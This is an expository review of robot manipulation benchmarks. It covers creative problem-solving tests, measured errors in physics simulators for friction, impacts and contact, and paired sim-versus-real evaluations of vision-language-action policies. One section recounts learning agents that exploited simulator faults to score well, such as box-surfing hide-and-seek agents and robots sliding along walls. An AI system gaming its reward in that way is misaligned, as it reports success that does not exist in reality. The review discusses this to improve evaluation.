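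Results for all 30 seed tasks are lower still. π0 averaged 8.5% and never succeeded on 15 of them, including the one with the wooden and metal cubes. A mutation can't lower the score on such tasks, so the drop from seed tasks to mutations comes from tasks the policies could sometimes do. Some mutations are easier than the original. On a task that involves putting a book into a full shelf, π0.5 succeeded 2% of the time on the seed version and 26% on the mutations.

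### Wrong strategy or missing skill

Success rates depended heavily on the type of mutation. The three fine-tuned policies almost always failed when the practised solution no longer worked, solving only 2% to 4% of pivots and 5% to 6% of traps. With one or two irrelevant objects added, they solved 12% to 18% of tasks, which is no worse than their average on seed tasks. The pivot scores are the closest RoboWits comes to measuring creative problem solving on its own.

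Two of the researchers examined 100 failed trials of pivots and traps to see what had gone wrong:

| What the policy did | Pivots | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a strategy that could not work, such as pushing a fixed object | 63% | 70% |
| Went to the right objects but made no progress | 17% | 8% |
| Reached for the wrong object | 4% | 6% |
| Did the right thing clumsily, such as dropping an object | 6% | 12% |
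| Unclear | 10% | 4% |

Far more failures came from wrong strategies than from clumsy execution. But Lin and colleagues took these trials from six tasks on which the policies did reasonably well in the seed version. A lack of basic skill is least likely to be the problem on those tasks, so the proportions may not hold for the other 24.

The categories also describe only what a policy did, not why. Lin and colleagues point out that a policy may follow a hopeless strategy because it lacks the movement that the right one requires. The seed demonstrations include most of the movements that the mutations need, but scooping is a clear exception. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't fully separate missing skills from poor reasoning.

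Elsewhere in the paper they are less cautious and call poor reasoning the main bottleneck, based on an experiment that gave π0 200 demonstrations per task instead of 50. On the dominoes task, its success rate rose from 70% to 94% on the seed version but only from 47% to 52% on the mutations. The extra demonstrations helped mainly with the version they covered, which does suggest a problem with reasoning.

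The same experiment on four harder tasks points the other way. With 50 demonstrations, π0 scored zero on all of them. With 200, it scored as follows:

| Task | Seed | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a ball on a tower | 12% | 5% |
| Make water overflow into a mug | 26% | 10% |
| Stand a tube upright in a bowl | 8% | 0% |
| Insert a cylinder into a hole | 22% | 8% |

The mutation scores rose on three of the four even though none of the extra demonstrations showed a mutated task, so at least some of the earlier failures must have come from poor control. The difficulty ratings also fit this explanation. They depend mostly on the number of steps, the precision required and whether both arms have to work together, and the VLAs' success falls from 47% at level 1 to 9% at level 2 and zero at level 5. Both problems are probably real, but the evidence doesn't establish which is larger.

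### The planner with perfect knowledge

The highest score in the RoboWits table belongs to a planner that is given the exact state of every object and whose actions always execute as commanded. The planner is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which chooses one of seven commands at each step: grasp an object, move it on top of another, drop it, turn it by 90 degrees, turn it upside down, hit one object with another, or declare the task finished. It receives the updated state after each action. It succeeded 97% of the time on the seed version of the cube task and 38% of the time on the mutations.

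Neither clumsy arms nor poor vision can explain that drop, so the mutations are harder for the planner itself. With the scripted controller, the same model has the same knowledge of the objects, but it has to specify the direction of each grasp and the exact offsets, and the movements can fail. Its success rate on seed tasks is 9% instead of 57%, so much of the difficulty evidently lies in turning a plan into successful movements.

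The 57% doesn't reliably measure how much of the reasoning GPT-4o can do, though, because the menu gives it some of the answers. The key step in the cube task is turning an object upside down, and one of the prompt's examples, meant to show the format of a command, turns a container upside down. Object names may also help. The task generator is told to name objects by their function, such as "high-friction pad" instead of "rubber mat". If the planner sees these names, it doesn't have to work out which object would stop a cup from sliding.

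Much of the score also comes from trying again. When Lin and colleagues made the planner commit to a full plan at the start, its success rate fell by 27 percentage points on seed tasks and 29 on mutations. Adjusting a plan after a failure is a legitimate part of problem solving, but in this simulation every action works as intended and the planner receives an exact account of the result. A real robot that pours water in the wrong place has to deal with a wet table, and may not notice the mistake.

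The menu can also limit the planner because it has no command for pushing or scooping. A planner that understood what the spoon was for would have to build the movement from grasping, moving and turning. This may be why Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o, did only slightly better in the same comparison, scoring 70% on seed tasks and 47% on mutations against GPT-4o's 61% and 44%. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models' reasoning, but a limited menu would produce a similar result.

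GPT-4o's failure on one task does look like a failure of reasoning. A pitcher of water is fixed to the table, and the robot has to get water into a mug. The solution is to drop a heavy object into the pitcher so that it overflows. This seems to require only grasping, moving and dropping, yet GPT-4o never succeeded on the seed version. The planner's results on other single tasks varied too much between runs to support firm conclusions.

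### What the simulator allows as a problem

The RoboWits verifier rejects any task the simulator can't represent. Its instructions rule out magnetism, heat, airflow and sticky materials, as well as objects with scratches, wear or accidental holes. The task generator has similar instructions. It must also avoid objects with moving parts and solutions that break something or permanently change its shape, with an exception for soft materials such as dough. Every object must be an everyday item with a 3D model. The verifier searches a local collection and an online library, tries to generate a model if it finds none, and rejects the task if that fails.

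These rules exclude many ways people improvise. In one seed task, the robot must collect a screw that is too small to grip, and the intended solution uses a dustpan and a spatula. Many people would look for a magnet, but no version of the task can include one. In another, the robot must stop a cup from sliding down a slope, which it can do with a cloth but never with tape. The robot also can't bend a wire into a hook, snap a stick to the right length or use tongs. Neither a score of 100% on RoboWits nor a low score would show whether a system can solve problems that require these methods.

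The verifier grades tasks as easy, hard or impossible to simulate, and rejects only the impossible ones outright. Liquids, soft objects and complicated contact between solid objects count as hard, so they can appear in the benchmark even though their simulated behaviour is less certain. The verifier also rejects solutions that depend on fast movements or extreme precision, on the grounds that they are unrealistic for the robot. KinDER includes tossing, balancing and drawers that open, but it has no magnets or tape either.

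Both teams acknowledge that their simulators leave things out. Huang and colleagues say theirs lacks some aspects of real physics and interaction. They argue that this matters less for KinDER because it targets "mid-level" reasoning about which objects to move and where, but accept that other kinds of physical reasoning depend more on realistic detail. They also chose to leave out randomness, hidden information, different robot bodies and cooperation between robots. Hidden information matters particularly for improvisation, because a robot often has to discover what an object is made of before it can find a new use for it. Their physical check was a single demonstration on a shelf task.

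Lin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated contact is imperfect. After trying three tasks on a physical robot, they concluded that their simulator trades some physical accuracy for speed, and they suspect that this makes the tasks harder than they would be in reality. If so, errors in the simulated physics can lower scores as well as raise them, and neither benchmark's results alone can show which has happened on a given task.

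## Comparisons of simulators with measured physics

The most direct way to find a simulator's errors is to compare simulated and real motion without involving a policy. Researchers track a real object with cameras, start a simulated copy from the same position, apply the same push and compare their movements. They have found that simulators predict a robot arm's motion through empty space fairly well but are much less reliable once the arm touches something.

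### How a simulator computes one time step

Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and advance time in steps of a few milliseconds. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out what happens in each step. The program first calculates how everything would move if nothing were touching, given the current velocities, gravity and the forces from the robot's motors. A collision routine then measures the gaps between nearby objects. It works only on shapes without hollows, so a cup or basket has to consist of several simpler pieces. Finally, the program looks for contact forces that keep the objects from passing through one another. The new velocities $v_{t+1}$ satisfy

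$$M v_{t+1} = M v_t + (\tau - b)\,\Delta t + J^{\top}\lambda$$

Here $M$ describes the masses and their distribution, $\tau$ is the motor forces, $b$ is gravity and the effects of rotation, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the time step. The contact impulses $\lambda$ are forces multiplied by $\Delta t$, and $J^{\top}$ converts them into effects on the moving parts.

Two rules restrict these pushes. Surfaces can push each other apart but can't pull each other together, and they push only while they touch. Coulomb's law then limits friction:

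$$\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\,\lambda_N$$

where $\lambda_N$ is the push at right angles to the surface, $\lambda_T$ is friction along it, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. For example, a block that weighs 10 newtons on a table with a coefficient of 0.3 stays put until something pushes it sideways with more than 3 newtons. After that it slides, with friction holding it back by 3 newtons.

Coulomb's law simplifies friction to a single number for each pair of materials. It assumes that friction is the same at every spot, in every direction and at every speed, and that rubbing never wears the surface smooth.

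Even with these simplifications, the equations are hard to solve because a contact can switch abruptly between sticking, sliding and separating, so developers take shortcuts. In three dimensions, the forces Coulomb's law permits form a cone, and many programs replace it with a pyramid so that the friction rule becomes a set of linear equations. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) traces this method to a 1997 paper by Anitescu and Potra. A four-sided pyramid that just fits inside the cone allows full friction in four directions but only 71% of it halfway between them. With friction, the equations can also have several solutions, as *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) points out, so which one the program returns is partly arbitrary.

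Simulators also take shortcuts when objects overlap. An object moving at one metre per second travels 4 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can end a step slightly inside a wall. Physics engines, the parts of simulators that compute motion, push the object back out in different ways. NVIDIA's PhysX removes the whole overlap within one step unless the user limits how fast it pushes the object out. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft and spreads the correction over several steps. Drake calculates the force as if a spring and a damper sat between the surfaces. Bullet improves its answer in repeated passes and may stop before the answer is accurate.

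### Two thousand pushes of a steel block

In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) measured how well Coulomb's law describes a simple push. A robot arm with a steel rod pushed a 9-centimetre square steel block 15 centimetres in a straight line, slightly off-centre so that the block turned. The arm made this push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces, while cameras tracked the block to within half a millimetre. The researchers also calculated the outcome with a standard model of pushing, which gave the same prediction for all four surfaces.

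| Surface | Spread of end positions (standard deviation) | Spread of rotation | Distance between the average end position and the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (hard plastic) | 5.5 mm | 3.2° | 31 mm |
| Delrin (hard plastic) | 3.4 mm | 1.3° | 47 mm |
| Plywood | 8.1 mm | 4.2° | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane (rubbery) | 11.7 mm | 4.5° | 13 mm |

The block's centre moved between 60 and 100 millimetres on average, so an error of 47 millimetres is very large. It occurred on Delrin, where the pushes were the most repeatable, so random variation can't explain it. On plywood, the prediction was about as close to the average as a typical real push was.

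In separate tests, Yu and colleagues slid the block back and forth and measured the friction directly. After 100 passes, the coefficient of friction had fallen by 22% on Delrin and 11% on plywood. On polyurethane, it rose from about 0.3 at low speed to about 1.0 at high speed, and was 1.5 times as high in some directions as in others.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, later found that the 2,000 pushes had not been quite identical. The robot dragged the block back to roughly the middle of the table after each push, so the block's starting angle to the surface varied. That matters if friction depends on direction, as it can on plywood because of the wood's fibres. Accounting for the starting angle reduced the typical error in predicting how far the block moved in the direction of the push from 8.6 to 3.4 millimetres on plywood and from 11.4 to 1.6 on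 polyurethane. Ma and Rodriguez attribute much of the remaining variation on the hard plastics to wear. By contrast, the 500 pushes they simulated with ordinary friction, which is the same in every direction, all followed a single path.

Real friction is therefore less random than it looks, but this doesn't help much in practice. To reproduce the pushes, a simulator would need measurements of the grain and wear of that particular table. Without them, even a simulator that predicts the average correctly will often be off by several millimetres.

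### Robot arms, rolling cones and thrown cubes

In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) had a six-jointed robot arm push a light plastic cube and repeated the movement 20 times. They ran the same commands in three simulators with a choice of five physics engines, leaving most settings at their defaults to find out what results a user without expert knowledge would get.

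The real cube moved 9.8 centimetres and turned by less than one degree. MuJoCo and one version of Bullet moved it about the right distance, 11.4 and 8.7 centimetres, but tipped it onto its side. The engines that kept it upright moved it less than 1.4 centimetres, and in one of them the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. Some of these failures came from small errors in the arm's path, which affected whether and where the gripper touched the cube. Collins and colleagues nevertheless considered the simulation of arm movement alone "largely solved".

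A follow-up, Collins, McVicar and colleagues' *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (2019), added rolling objects, again with 20 repeats and mostly default settings:

| Object | Real rolling time (mean ± standard deviation) | PyBullet |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic cylinder | 68 ± 7 s | 76 s |
| Wooden cylinder | 64 ± 12 s | 76 s |
| Plastic cone | 58 ± 4 s | 6.5 s |
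| Wooden cone | 56 ± 2 s | 6.5 s |

PyBullet, a simulator based on Bullet, came close to the real time for the cylinders, but they ended up in the wrong place. It stopped the cones after about a tenth of the real time. A second simulator, V-Rep, simulated the cones better with one of its engines, which let them roll for 68 seconds. But with every V-Rep engine the researchers tried, the arm missed the cylinders completely.

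Default settings may exaggerate the errors, so it is useful to know how accurate a simulator can be after careful tuning. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, took 550 recorded throws of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the throws:

| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
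|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Acosta and colleagues conclude that all three simulators reproduce the overall motion well, but the average includes some large errors. Sometimes the real cube bounced while the simulated one slid, and the two came to rest on different faces. A different resting face would matter in any task where the robot has to use the object afterwards.

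A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the coefficients needed to match its motion ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 across the simulators. Each fitted value partly compensates for other errors in that simulator's contact model, so entering the measured friction of a real spoon won't necessarily give the most accurate simulated spoon.

The same researchers tested Drake and MuJoCo on 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both predicted the main leg movements well during the 50 milliseconds around the impact. But when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated body twisted more than the real one. This is probably because a real foot touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting, while both simulators modeled contact at single points.

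General ratings of physics engines can be misleading for a particular task. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, rate MuJoCo's accuracy as high and Bullet's as medium, but in the cube throws MuJoCo's average position error was about 70% larger than Bullet's.

### Soft materials, liquids and touch

All of these measurements used rigid objects. Collins and colleagues left out liquids and objects that change shape because rigid-body simulators aren't designed for them. By Brown and colleagues' count, five of nine common engines support soft objects, but an engine can support a material without simulating it accurately. Few errors have been measured for liquids and soft objects, so the reasons for caution come mainly from known simplifications in how they are simulated.

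*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the differences between simulation and reality, lists many of these simplifications. Materials deform under pressure, and even a robot's own links can bend and vibrate. Complex flows in liquids and gases are chaotic, so a tiny initial difference can lead to a completely different outcome. For a task such as pouring, it may therefore be fairer to compare the range of simulated and real outcomes over many attempts than to expect a simulator to reproduce one splash. Impacts between hard objects pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that the vibrations after an impact differ unpredictably at each repetition.

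The nearest evidence on touch comes from force sensors. Collins and colleagues put one in the real arm's wrist and compared its readings with simulated ones. PyBullet's average error was about 10 newtons, while V-Rep's was in the tens of millions because the simulated wrist joint was unstable. They thought smaller time steps might fix this. The fault was hard to see in the arm's movement, which V-Rep reproduced about as well as PyBullet did. It would affect a policy that uses touch to find its way around a lid, though it might not affect one that uses only cameras.

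### Levering a lid and packing a box

How much these errors matter depends on the task. Suppose a robot has to pry the lid off a tin with a spoon, resting the spoon on the rim and pressing the handle down. The spoon's tip reaches 1 centimetre past the rim, under the lid, and the handle extends 15 centimetres on the other side. The lid pops off once the tip lifts it 2.5 millimetres, which takes a tilt of about 14.5 degrees.

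As the spoon tilts, the lid's downward force tends to push it back out, like a block sliding down a ramp. If only the friction between spoon and lid resists this, the spoon holds as long as the tangent of its angle is no more than the coefficient of friction, $\mu$. At 14.5 degrees the tangent is 0.26, so with a simulated coefficient of 0.30, the spoon holds and the lid comes off. If the real coefficient is 0.24, the spoon slips at 13.5 degrees, when it has lifted the lid by only 2.3 millimetres. An error of 0.06, a fifth of the simulated value, is therefore enough to make the attempt fail. Delrin lost slightly more than a fifth of its friction after 100 rubs.

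Stiffness can have the same effect. If the robot presses the handle of a perfectly rigid spoon down by 4 centimetres, the tip rises by 2.7 millimetres, which is enough. If bending in the real spoon takes up 1 of those centimetres, the tip rises by only 2 millimetres.

If a robot has to fit three blocks, each 9 centimetres wide, side by side in a box 30 centimetres wide, it has 3 centimetres to spare. Changing the friction coefficient from 0.30 to 0.24 lowers the force needed to slide a one-kilogram block from 2.9 to 2.4 newtons, and a typical arm can supply either. Three 11-centimetre blocks won't fit whatever the friction is. The simulator mainly has to get the sizes right, which is much easier than getting the friction right. With only half a millimetre to spare, though, the blocks could jam, and friction would matter again.

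Inaccurate simulated physics can matter even in tasks that seem as forgiving as packing, such as putting a can in a basket. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the physics engine often ruined correct placements in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark that uses PhysX. In one trial, a policy called LingBot-VA put the can in the basket and let go. The engine then calculated that the can was deep inside the basket's thin wall, although the two weren't touching, and corrected this false overlap in a single step. The can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

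Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlaps, typically about 2 centimetres deep, to a numerical threshold that mishandled very small pieces of the wall. On five tasks involving thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included a sudden movement of this kind. The researchers replayed these trials with the same robot commands but limited how fast the engine could push the object away. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, so the error did not cause all of them. The error had also sometimes helped the policy, as when a can thrown upwards landed back in the basket. Of the 19 successes that included such a movement, 10 became failures in the replay.

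With the threshold corrected, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before. The fault had also caused the benchmark to exclude solvable problems. RoboTwin skips any starting arrangement in which its own scripted demonstration fails, and on the can task most of the skipped arrangements involved an ejection.

The choice of physics engine made a large difference. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket with no robot present. PhysX ejected the can from the basket in 91% of these cases, and MuJoCo did so in 5%.

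### Why improvised solutions are especially exposed

An improvising robot considers many more actions than one repeating a practised skill, so it has more chances to encounter a simulator error. Suppose, for illustration, that it tries 1,000 unusual ways of opening a tin in simulation, of which five would work in reality. If 1% of the other 995 also succeed in the simulator, the simulation will produce about ten false solutions alongside the five real ones, and two thirds of the apparent solutions will fail on a real tin. For a given error rate, the share of false solutions grows as real ones become rarer.

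Training by trial and error makes this worse, because it reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it would work in reality. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes (Baker and colleagues, 2019) and the navigation robots that slid along walls both learned to exploit simulator errors. Collins and colleagues cite an older collection of anecdotes, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and others describe programs that reached their goals through faults in a simulation.

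Recent simulators still contain faults that a search could exploit. On RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, Zhou and colleagues looked for objects that moved with a gripper after it had opened. Their program flagged 179 of 4,800 trials. They checked 20 of these by eye, and in ten the object stuck to the open gripper or passed through it. In one trial, a plate rose 10 centimetres while touching only one finger. These seem to have been accidents, not tricks that the policies had learned. But a robot searching for a way to lift a flat object, such as the bank card in *RoboWits*, could easily find the fault that lifted the plate and record it as a solution.

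One safeguard is to repeat each apparent solution in a second simulator. Collins and colleagues describe a project that evolved movements for a small humanoid robot in one simulator, then used another to reject those that depended on unrealistic physics. This check would probably catch many faults like the ejected can, since PhysX and MuJoCo simulate it so differently. It wouldn't help with the spoon if both simulators modeled it as rigid and used the same wrong coefficient of friction.

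### Tasks that don't need precise physics

Supporters of simulated tests can reply that many reasoning failures have little to do with fine physical detail, and Huang and colleagues defend KinDER on these grounds. For example, if a robot keeps trying to lift a cup that is fixed to the table, the fault is in its reasoning, because the plan would fail at any coefficient of friction.

Some of the measurements support this reply. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 trials on 39 other tasks, compared with 721 before. Acosta and colleagues found that a wide range of stiffness and damping values reproduced their recordings about equally well, although the cube throws were sensitive to friction. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that a policy can transfer from an inexact simulator to a real robot if the policy tolerates the differences.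 Drones that learned to race with the help of simulation have beaten human champions.

The reply applies to tasks whose success depends mainly on sizes, positions and the order of actions. These include packing with room to spare, clearing objects out of the way, choosing a stick long enough to reach a button and noticing that a spoon is too wide for a cup. The reply is much weaker for levering, wedging, scooping, balancing, throwing and pouring, where a small difference in contact or flow can decide the outcome. Many of the most useful improvised tools depend on these actions.

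The reply is also stronger for some results than for others, even within one task. A rough simulation is enough to show that a robot can't solve the fixed-cup problem because it keeps trying to lift the cup, but showing that it can scoop the cube out with a spoon requires accurate simulated contact until the cube is on the table. A failure caused by a hopeless plan is therefore better evidence than a success that depends on delicate contact. But a success rate doesn't record why each trial failed, so someone still has to check whether the cause was a bad plan or a simulation error, such as the can being flung away.

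## Experiments that score the same robot programs in simulation and in reality

Measurements of friction and bounce show where a simulator is wrong, but not whether its errors affect comparisons between policies. A more direct check is to run the same policies in the simulator and on a physical robot and compare the scores. Several groups have done this with robot arms since 2024, and the scores from the best simulators closely match those from the real robots. But the groups tested few policies, mostly on picking up objects and putting them down.

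### How a paired experiment works

Researchers start with a real scene, such as a table with a plate, a bowl and a cup, and build a simulated copy. They give each policy the same instruction and score it by the same rule in both settings. After perhaps 20 to 50 trials in each setting, every policy has a real score and a simulated score.

The starting positions also have to match, either exactly or only in their range. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) matched only the range. They divided each object's starting area into a grid of 25 positions, drew one position per object for each trial, and gave every policy the same 25 arrangements. The exact positions may differ between simulation and reality. The researchers chose this approach so that the agreement between the two wouldn't depend on particular postures of the robot.

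Small differences in procedure can change the scores. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) found that policies sometimes reach the goal and then undo it before time runs out. A script that stops at the first success will therefore give higher scores than a person who judges the final scene. The wording of instructions also affects scores. At picking up objects, the VLA π0 came within one percentage point of its successor, π0.5, when instructions used the most common phrasing in the training data, but the gap was 14 points with other wording.

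### Correlation, rank correlation and MMRV

With $R_i$ and $S_i$ again for the real and simulated success rates of policy $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ for the averages over all $N$ policies, Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

Halving every simulated score, or taking 20 points off each, leaves it unchanged.

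Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s real and simulated ranks, and no policies tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), defined earlier, also accounts for how much misordered policies differ in real performance. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across all policies. A tie in simulation counts half as much as a reversal, because the formula penalises only the policy that is worse in reality instead of both.

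Suppose three policies score as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Simulated | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The real scores differ from their average by 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10, and the simulated ones by 0.117, −0.083 and −0.033. The products of these pairs add up to 0.025. Dividing that sum by $\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.0217}$ gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.91. B and C rank in the opposite order in simulation, so the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. B and C are 0.05 apart in reality, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.033.

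The simulator understates success by 27 percentage points on average, and none of the three measures reflects this. A laboratory that wants the best policy would correctly choose A, but one that requires a success rate of at least 70% would wrongly reject it, even though A succeeds 80% of the time in reality.

### From wheeled robots to arms

Later experiments followed the model of Kadian and colleagues' navigation experiment, in which fixing the wall-sliding flaw greatly raised the correlation between simulated and real results. For robot arms, the 2024 paper *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced the SIMPLER simulator and the MMRV measure. SIMPLER places a simulated arm and simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background. The images look realistic, but the method works only if the camera stays still. Jain, Zhang and colleagues point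 out in *PolaRiS* (2025) that most recent VLAs also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. These policies can depend heavily on that view. When Kim and colleagues blocked the wrist camera in their own simulator, π0.5's success rate fell to 2%, compared with 20% when they blocked the outside camera.

### Rebuilding a scene from video

PolaRiS avoids this problem by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions. The user films the scene for two to five minutes. A program represents it as many small, coloured, semi-transparent discs and adjusts them until they reproduce the video. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, can show the scene from any angle, including the wrist camera's. The program also extracts a solid surface for the physics engine, and an AI model turns photographs of each object into a 3D model. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.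 PolaRiS uses the simulator's default contact settings, and users estimate the objects' masses.

Jain and colleagues found that this alone gave a correlation too low to rank policies accurately, which they blame mainly on small visual differences such as missing shadows. So they recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 simulated scenes and, before testing each policy, trained it for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. None of the test scenes or objects appear in these demonstrations, so the policies can get used to simulated images without practising the test tasks.

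They then tested four VLAs on six tasks at two universities, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy on each task. The scores gave partial credit for progress. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.9, and the lowest for any task was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a shared programme of tests on physical robots. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, although their performance on real robots ranged from good to poor.

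To find out what caused the low correlation before adaptation, Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts within a single trial, using one policy on three tasks. In one version, the policy saw real images and the real arm copied the joint positions that the simulated arm had reached, and performance didn't fall. In the other, the policy saw simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands and the simulated arm copied the real one, and performance fell by about 25%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the simulated images were the main problem.

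That conclusion is slightly too strong. In the first version, the objects were real, so the experiment tested the simulated arm's motion but not simulated contact. In the second, the researchers judged success in the simulator, where the objects followed simulated physics, so some of the 25% could have come from errors in simulated contact. The experiment fits the earlier finding that simulators reproduce arm movements well, but it is weak evidence that they also simulate contact accurately.

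### Why two teams got different results for PolaRiS

SimFoundry also builds a scene from a video, but it can handle objects with moving parts, such as drawers. It uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. Its pipeline can run automatically, but in these paired experiments the researchers mostly used a manual tool to correct object positions.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested five policies on four easier tasks, just as their developers had released them. They tested three of the five on three harder tasks, after fine-tuning each on 50 real demonstrations per task. With 25 trials per policy and task, this makes 725 trials in each setting. They also rebuilt the scenes in PolaRiS and ran the same policies there. The table shows average success rates over the policies, with the correlation for each task:

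| Task | Policies | Real | SimFoundry | Correlation | PolaRiS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and a cup on a plate | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.88 | 3% | 0.50 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.92 | 1% | 0.82 |
| Put a cup in a lidded bin | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.91 | 0% | – |
| Put two fruits on a plate | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.96 | 13% | 0.48 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.91 | 50% | −0.40 |
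| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 1.00 | 5% | 0.51 |
| Clear five objects into a box | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.81 | 3% | −0.04 |

SimFoundry's mean correlation was 0.911 and its MMRV was 0.018. PolaRiS averaged about 0.31 on the six tasks where a correlation exists, far below the 0.9 that its developers reported.

The most important difference is that Ranawaka and colleagues left out the adaptation step. They wanted to test existing policies without adapting them, and Jain and colleagues had already found that PolaRiS ranks policies poorly without adaptation. Ranawaka and colleagues also tried a version of π0.5 that the PolaRiS team had adapted. It succeeded more often than the ordinary version, but they excluded it from the comparison.

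Low success rates made the correlations unstable. On the bin task, no policy succeeded in PolaRiS, so the correlation was undefined. On the drawer task, the correlation of 0.82 depends on a single success in 75 trials. Ranawaka and colleagues counted only complete successes, whereas Jain and colleagues gave partial credit, which can distinguish between two policies that never finish a task.

Other differences may also have contributed. The new tasks included drawers and lids, while the original six involved only loose objects. Two of the five policies, GR00T N1.7 and DreamZero, were not among the VLAs that Jain and colleagues tested, and neither was the older GR00T N1.6. Ranawaka and colleagues had to add an invisible flat surface to the table because the reconstructed tabletop was uneven enough for objects to roll. Nobody can tell how much each difference mattered without a run that includes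 the adaptation step.

The comparison shows that SimFoundry works better for testing unmodified policies. This is an advantage because an adapted policy differs slightly from the one its developers released. But the comparison doesn't contradict the PolaRiS result of 0.9, which applies to adapted policies.

### Policies that trained in the simulator

All of SimFoundry's correlations come from policies that had learned the tasks, or their general skills, from real robots. The same paper also contains results for policies fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations, and these show that the simulator is much less reliable when policies differ in their training. The table shows π0.5's success rates after fine-tuning on each kind of data:

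| Fine-tuning data | Drawer task, simulated | Drawer task, real | Bin task, simulated | Bin task, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

On the drawer task, the version trained on simulated data scores 40 points higher than the one trained on real data in simulation, but 40 points lower in reality. Ranawaka and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real scores for this task, based on three policies fine-tuned on real data. Across the six versions of π0 and π0.5 trained on simulated, real or mixed data, the correlation works out at 0.31.

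The contrast was even starker for a two-armed robot. Its policy, trained only on simulated demonstrations with a copy of the original objects, succeeded at a bin task in 97% of simulated trials and none of the real ones. Adding nine variants of the objects to the training data raised the real success rate to 28% but left the simulated rate at 97%.

A policy trained in a simulator can learn whatever works there, as Kadian and colleagues' robots did when they learned to slide along walls. It also trains on the simulator's images, which a policy trained only on real data has never seen. To compare policies fairly in simulation, they should therefore have similar exposure to the simulator. PolaRiS ensures this by training every policy on the same small amount of simulated data.

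### Larger benchmarks and borrowed scores

In MolmoSpaces, Kim and colleagues sought realism by assembling more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and 130,000 objects rather than copying particular rooms. Their benchmark has eight basic tasks, including picking, placing, opening, closing and navigation, and they tested released policies on it without fine-tuning.

They compared their simulated results with policies' earlier scores on real robots instead of running matching physical trials. For picking, those scores came from 752 RoboArena tasks, which used different scenes and objects. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

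A simulator apparently doesn't need to copy a room exactly to predict how well policies pick things up on average. But these averages can't show whether it would predict success in a particular kitchen. The scoring rules also differ. The simulator counts lifting an object by one centimetre as a success, while the real scores use RoboArena's rules for partial success.

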